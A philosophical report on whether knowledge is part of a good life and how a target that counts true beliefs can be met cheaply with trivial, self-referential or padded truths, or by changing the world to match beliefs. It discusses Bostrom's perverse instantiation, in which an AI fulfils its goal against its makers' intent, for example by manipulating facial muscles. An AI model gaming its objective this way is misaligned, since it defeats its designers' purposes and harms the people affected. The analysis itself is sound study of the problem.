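# How a target for human knowledge can be met cheaply, and whether the proposed repairs work

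## Knowledge as part of a good life, and how a target for it can be gamed

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life good for the person who lives it. It covers only what is good for someone in itself, so it excludes money and medicine, which people want for the sake of other things. It is also separate from a theory of morality. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a donation to charity may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the donor is an open question.

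Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted these theories into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his division. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever the person feels. Parfit objected to versions that simply add up satisfied desires. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free supply then satisfies. Those versions imply that becoming addicted is a benefit, which he found implausible. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The goods usually listed include friendship, achievement and knowledge.

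The division is shallower than it looks. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, argued that hedonism is itself an objective-list theory with one item, since it counts pleasure as good even for an ascetic who wants none.

### Why philosophers list knowledge

The argument that knowledge is part of a good life rests mostly on two imaginary cases. In one, a happily married person trusts a partner who is deceiving them, and never finds out. In the other, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a machine stimulates a person's brain to give them any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their life. The person does not know that they are in the machine. Many people think that both lives lack something, although they feel as good from the inside as the real thing. Knowledge is an obvious candidate for what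 is missing.

Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, pointed out that the deceived spouse lacks both the truth about the marriage and the faithful partner he or she wanted, so a desire theorist can explain the case by the second loss alone. To separate the two explanations, Hawkins compared four lives, in which a desire is either satisfied or frustrated and the person either knows which or does not. If the person has no wish to know, the two satisfied lives are best according to a desire theory. According to a theory that values only knowledge, the two informed lives are best, even though the desire is frustrated in one of them.

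Hawkins's case of dementia is cleaner than either of the famous ones. A woman late in life forgets her children and, because she does not realise it, feels no regret. Her life seems worse, even though nothing about the children has changed. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, gave the example of children whom a cult keeps ignorant of the world. He allowed that the guru might be kind, and that the children might grow up happy and even succeed at worthwhile things by accident. He thought most people would still find something important missing. His case extends Hawkins's point, which concerned only the significant facts of a person's own life, to knowledge of the world at large.

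Hedonists can accept that people recoil from the machine and still explain that reaction away. People who care about real activities for their own sake probably get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly, so the attitude is useful even if it is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved. The problem of gaming arises only for those who think knowledge belongs on the list.

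The members of this large group hold the view in different forms. Parfit wrote that the good things "might include" knowledge, along with moral goodness, having children and the awareness of true beauty, and he put being deceived among the bad things, but he did not endorse the list. He closed by describing a mixed view, on which knowledge has little or no value to a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka lists five goods (pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship), according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Best Things in Life*, his book for general readers. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) includes only "meaningful knowledge", which excludes some knowledge.

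Kauppinen called knowledge a staple of objective lists and cited Parfit and Fletcher, but Fletcher's own list omits it and contains only achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Fletcher suggested that adding knowledge could be double-counting, because where knowledge seems good for someone, the real good may be that the person has achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue. If he is right, a person who receives a thousand facts without effort or curiosity may have gained nothing.

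### Belief, justification and direction of fit

A true belief can fall short of knowledge, because a person can be right by luck. In Hawkins's example, Mary always believes good things about herself. While abroad with no news of her project, she believes that it is a great success. Her belief happens to be true, but she does not know that the project is a success.

Mary lacks justification. In the first of his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) said that a belief is justified if the person has evidence that makes it probable enough (he gave 0.95 as a sample threshold) and believes it because of that evidence. Others say that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually yields true beliefs. Hurka objected that a reliable process is like an accurate thermometer, and that a world is hardly better in itself for containing accurate thermometers. Responding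 to evidence, by contrast, is an exercise of reason, which philosophers since Plato have thought good in itself.

The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief, but most philosophers now think knowledge requires something more. Suppose Claire looks at a broken clock that always reads four, and it happens to be four. Her belief about the time is true and she has good evidence for it, but she is right by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* surveys the proposed additional requirements, such as that the belief must not be true by accident, or that it must come from an intellectual virtue.

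Philosophers disagree about whether justification adds to well-being or true belief is enough. Hurka values both truth and justification, and leans towards the view that justification alone is worth more than truth alone. Hawkins thinks that true belief is enough. She imagines Julia, who has a rich life and an accurate picture of it, every part of which is true by fluke. Julia believes that she travelled the world with a husband who loved her, and she did. Hawkins cannot see how better evidence would have made Julia's life better for her, although anyone who cared about Julia would have wanted her to have it, since nobody can count on such luck. Hawkins admits in a note that many readers will disagree and that she has struggled with the point herself. The disagreement matters to anyone designing a measure of knowledge, because true beliefs are much easier to count than justified ones.

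Another distinction, which philosophers call direction of fit, matters more for gaming. Belief and intention both involve a match between a mind and the world, but they differ in what should change when the match fails. If a door is open, someone who believes it is shut should drop the belief, while someone who intends it to be shut should shut it. In Hurka's account, direction of fit separates knowledge, in which the mind comes to match the world, from achievement, in which the world comes to match the mind.

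### From a good to a target

Someone can think that knowledge is good for people without thinking that anyone should produce as much of it as possible. Any theory of well-being is compatible with a strict ban on interfering in other people's lives, and Fletcher noted that the fact that a good would benefit someone doesn't by itself permit others to force it on them. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, described views on which people have a duty to promote goods such as knowledge and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy them, which makes knowledge partly something to respect.

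In an ordinary life knowledge is also one consideration among several. A parent deciding what a child should learn weighs it against friendship, rest and the child's own interests, and chooses subjects without stating what makes one worth choosing. Much of that judgement is lost once someone writes down a measure and tries to maximise it. One judgement that can be lost is Hawkins's view that people need an accurate and fairly detailed picture of their own lives, but that beyond that, more knowledge of this kind adds nothing. She doubts that she would be much better off if she suddenly remembered what she did on every day of a past year. A maximiser of true beliefs would restore all those memories, and would put them ahead of anything more important that took more effort to teach.

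In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this sort of failure perverse instantiation, which the EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of the book for an online reading group, someone asks an AI to make people smile and it works directly on their facial muscles. Such a capable system might well know what the person meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, and doing what the person meant is a different goal. The idea is much older than computers and appears in the stories of King Midas and of wish-granting genies. One reader of the summary noted that the genie in a story often twists the wish on purpose, whereas perverse instantiation needs no ill will, only a system that pursues the goal and nothing else.

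Two other examples of Bostrom's are closer to knowledge. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi. Bostrom used them to show that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, not to illustrate perverse instantiation. An agent that counts sand because its makers wanted sand counted is doing what they intended, but the same behavior would be a perverse instantiation if they had asked for knowledge.

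Another reader of *Superintelligence 12* objected that no sensible designer would build a mind to maximise a single quantity. People settle for what is good enough, and machines could do the same. That would limit the damage, since an agent that stops at a quota would not cover the world in sand-counters. It would do less to improve the quality of the result, because an agent that has to supply only a thousand true beliefs still has every reason to pick the easiest thousand.

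### The simplest target

The simplest knowledge target is to maximise the number of true beliefs that people hold. Write Bᵢ for the set of claims that person i believes, and T for the set of claims that are true. The score is then

N = Σᵢ |Bᵢ ∩ T|

which means: for each person, count the beliefs that are true, and add up the results. The formula contains two things that a maximiser can alter, the beliefs and the facts, and each offers a cheap way to a high score. Either route can be gaming, in the sense of scoring well on a measure by means that do not bring about what the measure was meant to track.

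Teachers alter beliefs, and there is generally nothing wrong with that. But the target counts every truth equally. If each of a town's 10,000 residents memorised the first hundred decimal places of pi from a leaflet, they would add close to a million true beliefs, one per resident for each decimal place, minus the few they already had. A course on how vaccines work would take far longer and might add a few dozen per resident.

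The other way to raise the score is to change the world to match people's beliefs. Suppose all 10,000 residents believe that the bridge outside town is green, when it is grey. A letter to every household could correct them, but painting the bridge green would also add 10,000 true beliefs, and it would be cheaper. The score counts how many beliefs match the world, regardless of which was changed to fit the other.

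Subtracting false beliefs would not change the comparison, because the letters and the paint each remove one false belief per resident. Not all philosophers think a measure of well-being should subtract false beliefs. Rice, in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, argued that they can have bad effects or stand in the way of goods, but do not directly make a life worse.

Requiring justification has more effect, but only on one of the routes. Easy truths would still count, because a leaflet from a reputable source is good evidence about the digits of pi. The residents' belief about the bridge is a harder case because someone has made it true without their knowing. It now looks rather like Claire's belief about the time, which is right by luck, so a measure of knowledge in the strict sense might leave it out. On Hawkins's view of well-being, the luck would make no difference to how good the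 belief is for the residents.

The first cases involve easy truths: grains of sand and telephone directories, beliefs about one's own beliefs, and language models scored on the share of their statements that are true. In later cases, the facts change. These include a benefactor who reshapes the world to fit what people believe, a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which one false belief makes many others accurate, and forecasters and learning machines that alter the things they are scored on. The report then tests two proposed repairs against these cases: Hurka's, which gives more weight to truths that are general and explain a great deal, and valuing understanding instead of belief.

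## Grains of sand and telephone directories: whether trivial truths are worth anything

Philosophers who doubt that truth is good in itself look for truths that nobody would want. In a standard example from Ernest Sosa, someone at the beach counts the grains in a handful of sand and so comes to believe something true that nobody believed before. It is hard to see what the counter has gained. *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) quotes another example from William Alston, who presented it as a common complaint that if accumulating truths were the only goal of thinking, people could do nothing better with their time than memorise telephone directories.

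In the second of his Uehiro Lectures, Hurka (2023) contrasted the number of blades of grass in a lawn with a fundamental scientific law, which he thinks is very much worth knowing for its own sake. He also recalled an unsuccessful job interview at Harvard many years earlier, in which Robert Nozick asked him whether it is intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. Hurka said his answer was not as good as it might have been.

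### The argument from trivial truths

These examples support an argument against the view that truth is the only thing that makes a belief good:

1. If truth is the only thing that makes a belief good, then every true belief is good, and each is as good as any other.
2. In that case, a large enough stock of trivial true beliefs is better than a small stock of deep ones.
3. But it is not better.
4. So truth is not the only thing that makes a belief good.

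Michael DePaul, in another passage that Treanor quotes, made a similar argument using equal numbers of beliefs. He compared the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it with the same number of justified true beliefs about simple sums and whatever is passing through one's mind. DePaul suspected that most people would think the scientific beliefs better. If only truth mattered, the two sets would be equally good, so any preference between them counts against the view that only truth matters. The argument doesn't require anyone to judge how a vast number of trivial truths adds up, or to say that trivial truths are worthless. Treanor replies that one sentence can contain more truth than another, so equal numbers of beliefs need not contain equal amounts of truth.

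Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide whether a trivial truth is worth very little, nothing, or nothing unless it reaches a certain level of significance. The choice has little effect on how people should spend an afternoon, but it greatly affects what a maximiser of knowledge would do.

### Good inquiry and a good life

Much of the literature on trivial truths is about epistemic value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes this as the value of successes in thinking, such as true belief, knowledge and understanding. A welfare good, by contrast, has to make the person's own life go better, and a belief might succeed as thinking without doing that.

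Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Normativity*, sets out Sosa's view that a critic can apply the standards of many activities without thinking the activities worthwhile. Someone who has come to abhor guns can still tell a good shot from a bad one, and someone who thinks the card game whist is a waste of time can still judge a player's moves. Grimm applies this to a careless guess at the number of specks of dust on a desk, which is bad inquiry even if it happens to be right. This is hard to explain for philosophers who say that truths about dust have no epistemic value and that a belief is justified only because of its connection to something with such value. Sosa's account avoids the problem because the standards of inquiry apply to dust whether or not dust matters. Grimm thinks the account has other difficulties.

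In the town where every resident memorises a hundred digits of pi, each of those beliefs could fully meet the standards of inquiry, and it would still be unclear whether any resident's life was better for it. Some philosophers go further and deny that trivial truths have even epistemic value. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) thought it ridiculous to say that a person who turns down an evening with the telephone book of Topeka, Kansas, has missed a chance to enrich himself epistemically.

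### A very small value

Hurka thinks trivial knowledge has only minimal value. On his view, the value of what a person knows depends on how many things they know and how significant each one is. Counting the grass in a lawn is almost always counterproductive, because it keeps the person from doing something better.

Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch similarly think that learning even the dullest truth would be good if it had no downside. Kvanvig's main evidence is that people have long thought of a perfect mind as one that knows everything. By that standard, a mind that knew everything except how much grass was in the lawn would fall slightly short of perfect.

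This works well for ordinary people. Suppose a trivial truth is worth 0.001 units and a good grasp of a major scientific theory is worth 10. Suppose also that memorising a telephone number takes thirty seconds and learning the theory takes ten hours. In ten hours, someone could memorise 1,200 numbers from the directory, worth 1.2 units in total, so learning the theory is a much better use of the time.

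But the answer also depends on how long each takes to teach. The theory is worth 10,000 times as much as a telephone number, so teaching it is the better use of time only if it takes less than 10,000 times as long. If the theory takes ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, teaching telephone numbers is better once each one takes less than 3.6 seconds.

An optimiser, meaning a person or system that pursues only the score, might find such a way. A million trivial truths at 0.001 units each come to 1,000 units, as much as a hundred people would gain by each learning a major theory. A million is also roughly the number of true beliefs the town would gain from its leaflets about pi. Assigning each truth a smaller value does not solve the problem. If each is worth a millionth of a unit, the optimiser needs a billion of them to reach 1,000 units, and it can supply them if each takes almost no effort.

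If deep truths were as easy to supply as trivial ones, the optimiser would supply both, and nobody would be worse off for also knowing some telephone numbers. The harm comes when trivial truths compete with deep ones for a learner's time or memory, or when knowledge of any sort competes with sleep and friendship. Hurka's remark about effort applies to a person who has better things to do, and he never offered it as protection against an optimiser. Another of his devices would help. He sorts truths into kinds and gives each further truth of the same kind less value.

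### No value at all

If a trivial truth is worth nothing, so are a million of them. But it is hard to show that trivial truths are worthless, because people who call them worthless may only be thinking of the trouble of learning them.

Ryan (2014), in *The Value of Knowledge*, challenged an argument based on the work of John Greco, who thinks that knowledge is an achievement and that achievements are part of a good life. It seems to follow that knowing even a pointless truth has some value for its own sake. The standard reply to anyone who found this hard to believe was that the value is there, but the time and effort of getting the knowledge outweigh it. Ryan tried to rule out that reply by describing a case in which someone learns a pointless truth with very little time or effort. So little is spent that it can't outweigh much, and so it can't explain why the knowledge seems worthless.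 Because Greco's argument is about the good life, Ryan's case bears on well-being more directly than most of this literature.

Whiting makes the same point about a hair in *The Good and the True (or the Bad and the False)*. Someone with plenty of room for new beliefs could learn the colour and length of one particular hair on Whiting's head while giving up little or nothing. Whiting thinks learning this might not be bad for the person, but would surely not be good. Grimm considered a being with unlimited time, and wrote that immortality would be a dreary prospect if such a being eventually found it worthwhile to count the dust on a desk.

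Whiting also had a more general objection to the explanation that trivial truths take up too much time and memory. Every belief takes up some of a finite person's time and memory. If that is enough to cancel the value of a trivial truth, then a belief's truth alone never makes it good overall to hold, and some further benefit is always needed. Whiting found it hard to see how this differs from saying that truth as such is worth nothing.

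A defender can still appeal to God, who knows every hair without giving anything up, and whose knowledge seems to be part of what makes him perfect. Whiting answered that this shows at most that it is good to believe every truth, which does not imply that each truth is good to believe by itself. Grimm's answer, that what is good for God may not be good for people, is more useful for a theory of well-being. Theologians have traditionally counted simplicity, meaning a lack of complexity, as a perfection in God, but a human being without complexity would be very badly off.

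A single case like Ryan's cannot distinguish his view from Hurka's. If a trivial truth were worth 0.001 units, nobody would notice the benefit of learning one, even if it took no effort, so Hurka can agree that such a truth seems worthless. A more revealing case would involve so many trivial truths that their combined value would be noticeable if each had even a tiny value.

In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Wrenn calls a truth pointless if nothing can be said for or against believing it except that it is true. One example is the number of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, divided by the number of Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas. Wrenn then asks what people ought to be willing to give up for such truths. Someone who would not forgo one more bite of chocolate cake to save the Mona Lisa is making a mistake about what matters. So people ought to make at least some sacrifices for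 beauty, and the same goes for pleasure. Wrenn could find no sacrifice that people ought to make for pointless truths. Someone who would not put up with a ten-minute headache in return for a billion of them is not undervaluing truth. If each were worth even 0.001 units, a billion would be worth a million units, and turning them down to avoid a headache would be an enormous mistake.

Wrenn concluded that if truth has any intrinsic value, it has less than any other good. The best explanation, Wrenn suggested, is that it has none. Another possible explanation is that each extra truth adds less value than the one before. If the first were worth 0.001 units and each later one half as much as its predecessor, no number of them would add up to 0.002 units, and the headache would not be worth it. Wrenn set this aside in a note, arguing that the intrinsic value of one true belief should not depend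 on how many others a person has. Hurka, who lets extra truths of the same kind lose their value, would not accept that restriction.

Wrenn also has to explain why so many people think it better to know everything. One suggestion is that caring about truth for its own sake is useful, because curious people make discoveries that turn out to matter. Another, which Wrenn takes from Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson, is that people who value something as a means often come to value it as an end. Either could make omniscience seem ideal to people, even if pointless truths have no value.

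Wrenn's argument covers only true belief. Wrenn leaves open whether knowledge or understanding is a separate and better good, and sees nothing wrong with preferring to know two pointless truths rather than merely believe three hundred. Hurka could therefore accept the argument and still say that knowing a pointless truth has some value. But it is hard to believe that having good evidence for the billion truths would make the headache worthwhile.

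### Which truths are trivial

Anyone who gives trivial truths no value has to say which truths are trivial, and the answer can vary from person to person. Whiting does not care how many threads are in an office carpet, but someone offered a billion dollars to count them would care a great deal.

A popular solution is to count only truths on topics that interest people. Goldman came to this view after considering questions such as who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics and what is the 323rd entry in the Wichita, Kansas, telephone directory. Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm (2012) defended a version of it in *Getting it Right*. They compared the belief that the expansion of the universe is speeding up with the belief that an even number of people have visited the David Hume memorial. They argued that the first is more significant because it answers a question that people think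 worth asking, out of curiosity or for practical reasons. What people are curious about depends on human psychology and on their upbringing.

An optimiser could also change what people are curious about. It might be easier to make a town fascinated by telephone numbers than to teach it physics, and knowing the numbers would then count toward the target. Parfit's drug worked in much the same way, by creating a craving that was easy to satisfy. Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm noted that people regard someone who obsesses over trifles as odd or even pathological, but said that such a person is not mistaken in any substantial sense. That makes it difficult to explain what would be wrong with the town's new interest.

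### A threshold

A third answer is that knowledge has value only if it is significant enough. Hurka mentioned that the philosopher Gwen Bradford says something similar about achievements. Suppose significance runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 10. Knowing how many blades of grass are in a lawn scores close to 0, so it adds no value, and neither does knowing a billion facts like it. So an optimiser would have no reason to hand out telephone directories.

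Hurka objected that, under a threshold, a million truths that score 9.9 are worth nothing together, while a single truth that scores 10.1 is worth more than all of them despite being barely more significant than any one. He found this hard to accept and went on assuming that all knowledge has at least some value, but he added that anyone who prefers a threshold could put one into his account.

Counting only the part of the score above the threshold softens the jump. A truth that scores 10.1 is then worth 0.1 units, so it still outweighs the million truths just below the threshold, but only by that amount. However, very small values now reappear just above the threshold. A million truths that score 10.1 are worth 100,000 units in total, while a thousand truths of the highest possible significance, at 90 units each, are worth 90,000.

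With or without the change, an optimiser would look for the truths that are easiest to learn among those that pass. If the threshold excludes the number of grains on a beach but admits the beach's history, people will end up knowing a great deal about the history of beaches. That would be better than knowing grain counts, but how much better depends on where the threshold is, and nobody can set it without first having a scale of significance.

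### False belief as bad

Whiting suggests that philosophers have confused two principles: that it is good to believe something if and only if it is true, and that it is bad to believe something if and only if it is false. Because of trivial truths, Whiting rejects the first and keeps the second. On this view, someone who is wrong about the number of grains is in a bad state in one respect, while someone who has never thought about the sand is missing nothing.

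Lynch had argued that nobody likes to be wrong, which suggests that people value believing the truth. Whiting compared this with a runner who is embarrassed not to win a marathon but would be equally embarrassed by the attention that comes with winning. The runner would prefer to finish in the middle or stay at home. Similarly, someone can dislike being wrong without having a general wish to be right. Whiting also thought it better to have neither a true belief nor a false one than to have one of each.

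This comparison does not settle whether truth is always good. If a true belief is worth one unit and a false belief is worth minus two, having neither is better than having both, even though the true belief has some value. The claim that truth is not always good has to rest on the trivial examples, which Whiting admits are not decisive.

The principle about falsehood would also fail as a target, because a person with no beliefs at all would get a perfect score by having no false ones. Whiting was not proposing a target, and grants that it is often good to believe the truth, so there would be other reasons not to remove all of people's beliefs. Rice holds that false beliefs do not directly make a life worse, which is compatible with Whiting's view because Rice's claim is about well-being and Whiting's is mainly about epistemic value.

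### Truth as a fundamental value

Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, accepts that collecting trivial truths would be foolish but still holds that truth is valuable for its own sake, as friendship and beauty are. The claim is about truth as a kind of thing, so it can hold even if some truths have no value, just as tigers are fierce even though a few are tame. Ahlstrom-Vig and Grimm made the related logical point that even if only true beliefs have fundamental epistemic value, it doesn't follow that all of them do. If they are right, the argument from trivial truths fails at its first step.

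Pritchard then argued that a preference for deep truths is itself a sign of caring about truth. Someone who would rather learn about the fundamental nature of the universe than count the spoons in a kitchen cupboard is not giving up truth for some other good. Pritchard compared inquiry to making a map. A map that shows one small corner of a region in great detail is worse than a rough one that gets the main features of the whole region right, even if the detailed map contains more facts. On this view, a truth is significant if it gives a person a better grip on reality.

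Kvanvig once said that a truth loses its value if it does little to explain things or to improve people's understanding of the universe. Whiting replied that the explanation or the understanding must then be what is good, since the truth is worth nothing without it. The same objection may apply to Pritchard's appeal to a grip on reality. Pritchard's likely defence is that a better grip on reality just is a better grip on the truth, so there is only one good, and the mistake was to measure it by counting beliefs.

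That is a plausible description of what a person who cares about truth would want, but it is harder to turn into instructions for an optimiser. A mapmaker with common sense knows to draw the coast before trivial details, but an optimiser needs a number for how much each truth adds to the map. Pritchard gives no such number, and expects people to disagree about what is really important.

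## Beliefs about one's own beliefs: how truths are counted

Some truths require only a mind to believe them, so a person can collect them without learning anything about the rest of the world. If a knowledge target simply counts true beliefs, these are the easiest way to meet it, easier even than memorising a telephone directory, because they need no outside source.

### Four ways to make truths

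Suppose that Anna, who lives in the town with the grey bridge, believes that the bridge is green. If she notices this, she gains another belief, that she believes the bridge is green. She can go on to believe that she believes that she believes it, and so on without end. Each of these further beliefs is true as long as she has the one before it, even though her belief about the bridge is false. If the score subtracted false beliefs, Anna would lose one point for the bridge and gain a point for every further belief.

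Logical padding starts from a single truth. If it is raining, then "it is raining or the moon is cheese" is also true, and so is any other sentence that begins "it is raining or". So is "it is not the case that it is not raining". *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor 2013) quotes the philosopher Marian David, who called such truths redundant "garbage". Joining n separate truths with "and" produces another 2ⁿ − n − 1, one for each combination of two or more, so 20 truths give 1,048,555 new ones and 30 give more than a billion.

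Arithmetic is an even simpler source of truths. One is less than two, two is less than three, and so on for every whole number. Anyone who understands the pattern has excellent grounds for believing each of these truths.

Some thoughts are true whenever anyone thinks them. Nobody can be wrong in thinking "I am now thinking", because having the thought creates the fact that makes it true. Someone who had this thought once a second for sixteen hours a day would collect 57,600 truths a day, each about a different moment, and about 21 million a year.

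Counting only knowledge, rather than all true beliefs, would exclude very little of this. Hurka thinks a true belief is knowledge only if the fact that makes it true also helps explain why the person is justified in holding it, for example by causing some of the evidence. That rules out Claire's belief about the time, since the actual time doesn't affect what the broken clock reads. But Anna's thinking explains very well why she is justified in believing that she is thinking. It is less clear whether sums meet the condition, because numbers do not cause anything, but a condition that excluded sums would probably exclude the rest of mathematics too.

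### A score with no ceiling

Each of these methods can be repeated indefinitely, so a plain count has no upper limit. Whether there is a limit to how many beliefs a person can hold depends on what it takes to have a belief. Michael Williams, another philosopher whom Treanor quotes, believes that his dog is in the garden, and asks whether he also believes that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia. If he does, he has countless beliefs about the dog. Some theories of the mind imply that everyone has infinitely many beliefs. On those theories, everyone's score is already infinite, and teaching cannot raise it.

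If only beliefs that someone has formed count, the score is finite. Most people probably lose track after a few rounds of "I believe that I believe", and nobody could remember a billion combinations of thirty facts. But these limits come from human memory, attention and lifespan, and nothing in the measure keeps them in place. A teacher would reach them almost at once and go back to teaching something else. An optimiser that could enlarge people's memories or speed up their thoughts would have a reason to do so, and could use the extra capacity for more beliefs of the same kind.

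Subtracting false beliefs does not help if we also count beliefs that follow logically from others. Treanor, in *Truth and Epistemic Value*, quotes an argument by David Vander Laan about two possible worlds that differ on some claim P. Take any claim Q that is true in both. Then "if Q, then P" is true in the world where P is true and false in the world where P is false. A single difference therefore produces as many differences as there are shared truths. Anna's mistake multiplies in the same way. If she believes everything that follows from her beliefs, she also believes that if snow is white then the bridge is green, and endless other falsehoods of that form. She then has infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones, so subtracting the false from the true gives no definite answer.

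The beliefs need not even be confident. Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* discusses measures of how close credences (degrees of confidence from 0 to 1) are to the truth. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so a lower score is better. A credence of 0.5 in a truth scores 0.25, a credence of 0.501 scores 0.249001, and certainty scores 0. If people earn credit for the amount by which their score falls below 0.25, certainty in a truth earns 0.25 and a credence of 0.501 earns 0.000999, so 251 truths held at 0.501 earn more than one held with certainty.

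Talbot compares someone who is almost certain of all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with someone who has only slight leanings about whether there are particles at arbitrary places and times. If the credits add up, enough slight leanings are worth more than all human wisdom. This is a version of Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very good ones. Some ethicists accept Parfit's conclusion because they think every way of avoiding it is worse. Talbot thinks epistemologists don't have this reason to accept their version, since they can say that accuracy about boring topics has no value, or so little that no amount of it matches accuracy about an interesting one.

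### DePaul's comparison and the size of a truth

DePaul, too, compared beliefs about sums and passing thoughts with beliefs from a scientific theory, to argue that truth is not the only thing that makes beliefs good. DePaul's comparison used equal numbers of each, but an optimiser could supply a million beliefs about sums and passing thoughts for every belief in the theory.

The argument assumes that equal numbers of truths contain equal amounts of truth. Treanor thinks nobody has given a reason to believe this. Suppose Affan has a daughter and a son, and an inquirer can learn either "Affan has a daughter" or "Affan has a daughter and a son". She would choose the longer sentence, and her desire for truth is enough to explain this, because the longer sentence contains more truth.

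Treanor argues that the usual examples may not compare one truth with one truth. This is a reply to the objection that the longer sentence differs from those examples because it is really two truths joined by "and". A sentence giving the distance between two grains of sand looks like a single truth, but it could be rewritten to state that x is a grain of sand, that y is a grain of sand, and that they are so many millimetres apart, which makes three truths. Adding that x exists and that y exists makes five. The sentence "stars are formed when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse due to gravity" also contains several truths, without using the word "and". Bertrand Russell said that even "Socrates is dead" is two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now.

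Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring the whisky in a bottle by passing it round and counting the swigs. That method fails even though swigs are roughly the same size, and one sentence can contain vastly more than another. Scoring a text by splitting it into claims has the same problem.

A natural remedy is to break every sentence into atomic truths, each stating exactly one thing, and count those. Several early twentieth-century philosophers, including Russell, hoped for a language that would make this possible. In the later paper, Treanor uses a tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland to explain why it probably isn't possible. The pamphlet's 37 sentences contain far less truth than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and would still contain less if someone rewrote the whole encyclopaedia as one sentence. A reader learns from the pamphlet that the castle is sandstone, but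 does not learn everything about what sandstone is. A translation into atomic truths would have to spell that out, adding information the pamphlet never contained.

So far this shows only that DePaul's comparison is unproven. The theory might contain more truth than the sums, or it might contain the same amount and be better for some other reason. To say that it contains more, Treanor needs a way to measure truth other than counting sentences.

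### Number, distance and similarity

*The Measure of Knowledge* considers three possible measures of a person's knowledge: the number of truths the person knows, the distance between the actual world and other worlds the person cannot rule out, and the similarity between the world and the person's picture of it.

Treanor has several objections to measuring knowledge by the number of truths known. One is that an adult is plainly less ignorant than a ten-year-old, yet if there are infinitely many truths, both are ignorant of the same number, because taking a finite number from an infinite number leaves the same infinite number. Another is that beliefs may not come in separate pieces. David Lewis pointed out that no scrap of a map shows that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy and nothing else, since any scrap that shows this also shows something about their borders or their shape. If what a person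 believes is like a map, there is no correct answer to how many beliefs the person has.

The most important objection here applies even if beliefs can be counted. Smith travels the world and learns everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Jones lives in a small windowless room with a tape measure, which he pulls out again and again, memorising the reading each time. When Smith discovers that the universe contains billions of galaxies, Jones discovers that on pull number 32,535,113 the tape reads between 55 and 56 inches. Jones works fast enough to learn at least one truth for every atomic truth that Smith learns. By count, he knows at least as much as Smith, but he remains almost completely ignorant. An optimiser of N would produce something very close to Jones, who even creates the facts he learns.

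Distance would explain why Smith knows more. Philosophers often imagine possible worlds, complete ways that things could have been, as lying nearer to the actual world or further from it depending on how much they differ from it. Let E be the set of worlds in which everything a person knows is true. The person's ignorance is then

D = the greatest distance from the actual world to any world in E

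and the smaller D is, the more the person knows. Learning that the number of threads in a shirt is even brings the furthest world in E only slightly closer. Learning that there are electrons brings it much closer, because a world without electrons would be very different from ours.

This measure would stop two of the four methods for making truths. Sums are true in every possible world, so learning them never shrinks E. Padding adds nothing either, because "it is raining or the moon is cheese" is true in every world where it is raining. But the same reasoning makes all of mathematics worthless. It also implies that someone who knew every fact about the smallest particles would learn nothing from chemistry or biology, if the facts about particles settle the rest. Treanor's more basic complaint is that nobody has a good account of what distance between worlds is, and the existing accounts explain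 it by how similar the worlds are.

Treanor therefore appeals to similarity directly. How much a person knows is how closely the world resembles the way that person's knowledge represents it. The representation need not be complete. A portrait of Genghis Khan can be a better or worse likeness even though it leaves open the year of his birth and whether he ever tasted spearmint. Smith's picture of the world is a fair likeness, while Jones's barely resembles it. An inquirer who prefers deep truths is like a gold miner who prefers rich veins to dust. The miner prefers the veins because they hold more gold, so his preference does not show that he wants something else.

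If Treanor is right, DePaul's theory is better than the sums because it contains more truth, and people's only mistake was to measure truth by counting truths. This explains the preference well, but Treanor admits that it is not yet a full theory. Nobody knows what similarity consists in, and the proposal depends on answering well-known objections to the idea that some things are more similar overall than others, regardless of anyone's interests.

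In *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, Sass brings the idea closer to a measure by imagining a score from 0 to 1 for how far a set of claims represents a whole world, where 1 means the set represents every state of affairs in that world. A truth is significant to the extent that adding it raises the score. Padding adds little to this score too. Someone who hears that a distant object is "green or a cow" will ask which, because the sentence leaves more possibilities open than "green" does. Sass suggests that size, generality, informativeness and being about something fundamental can all make a truth more significant, but gives no formula for combining them and calls the model a toy.

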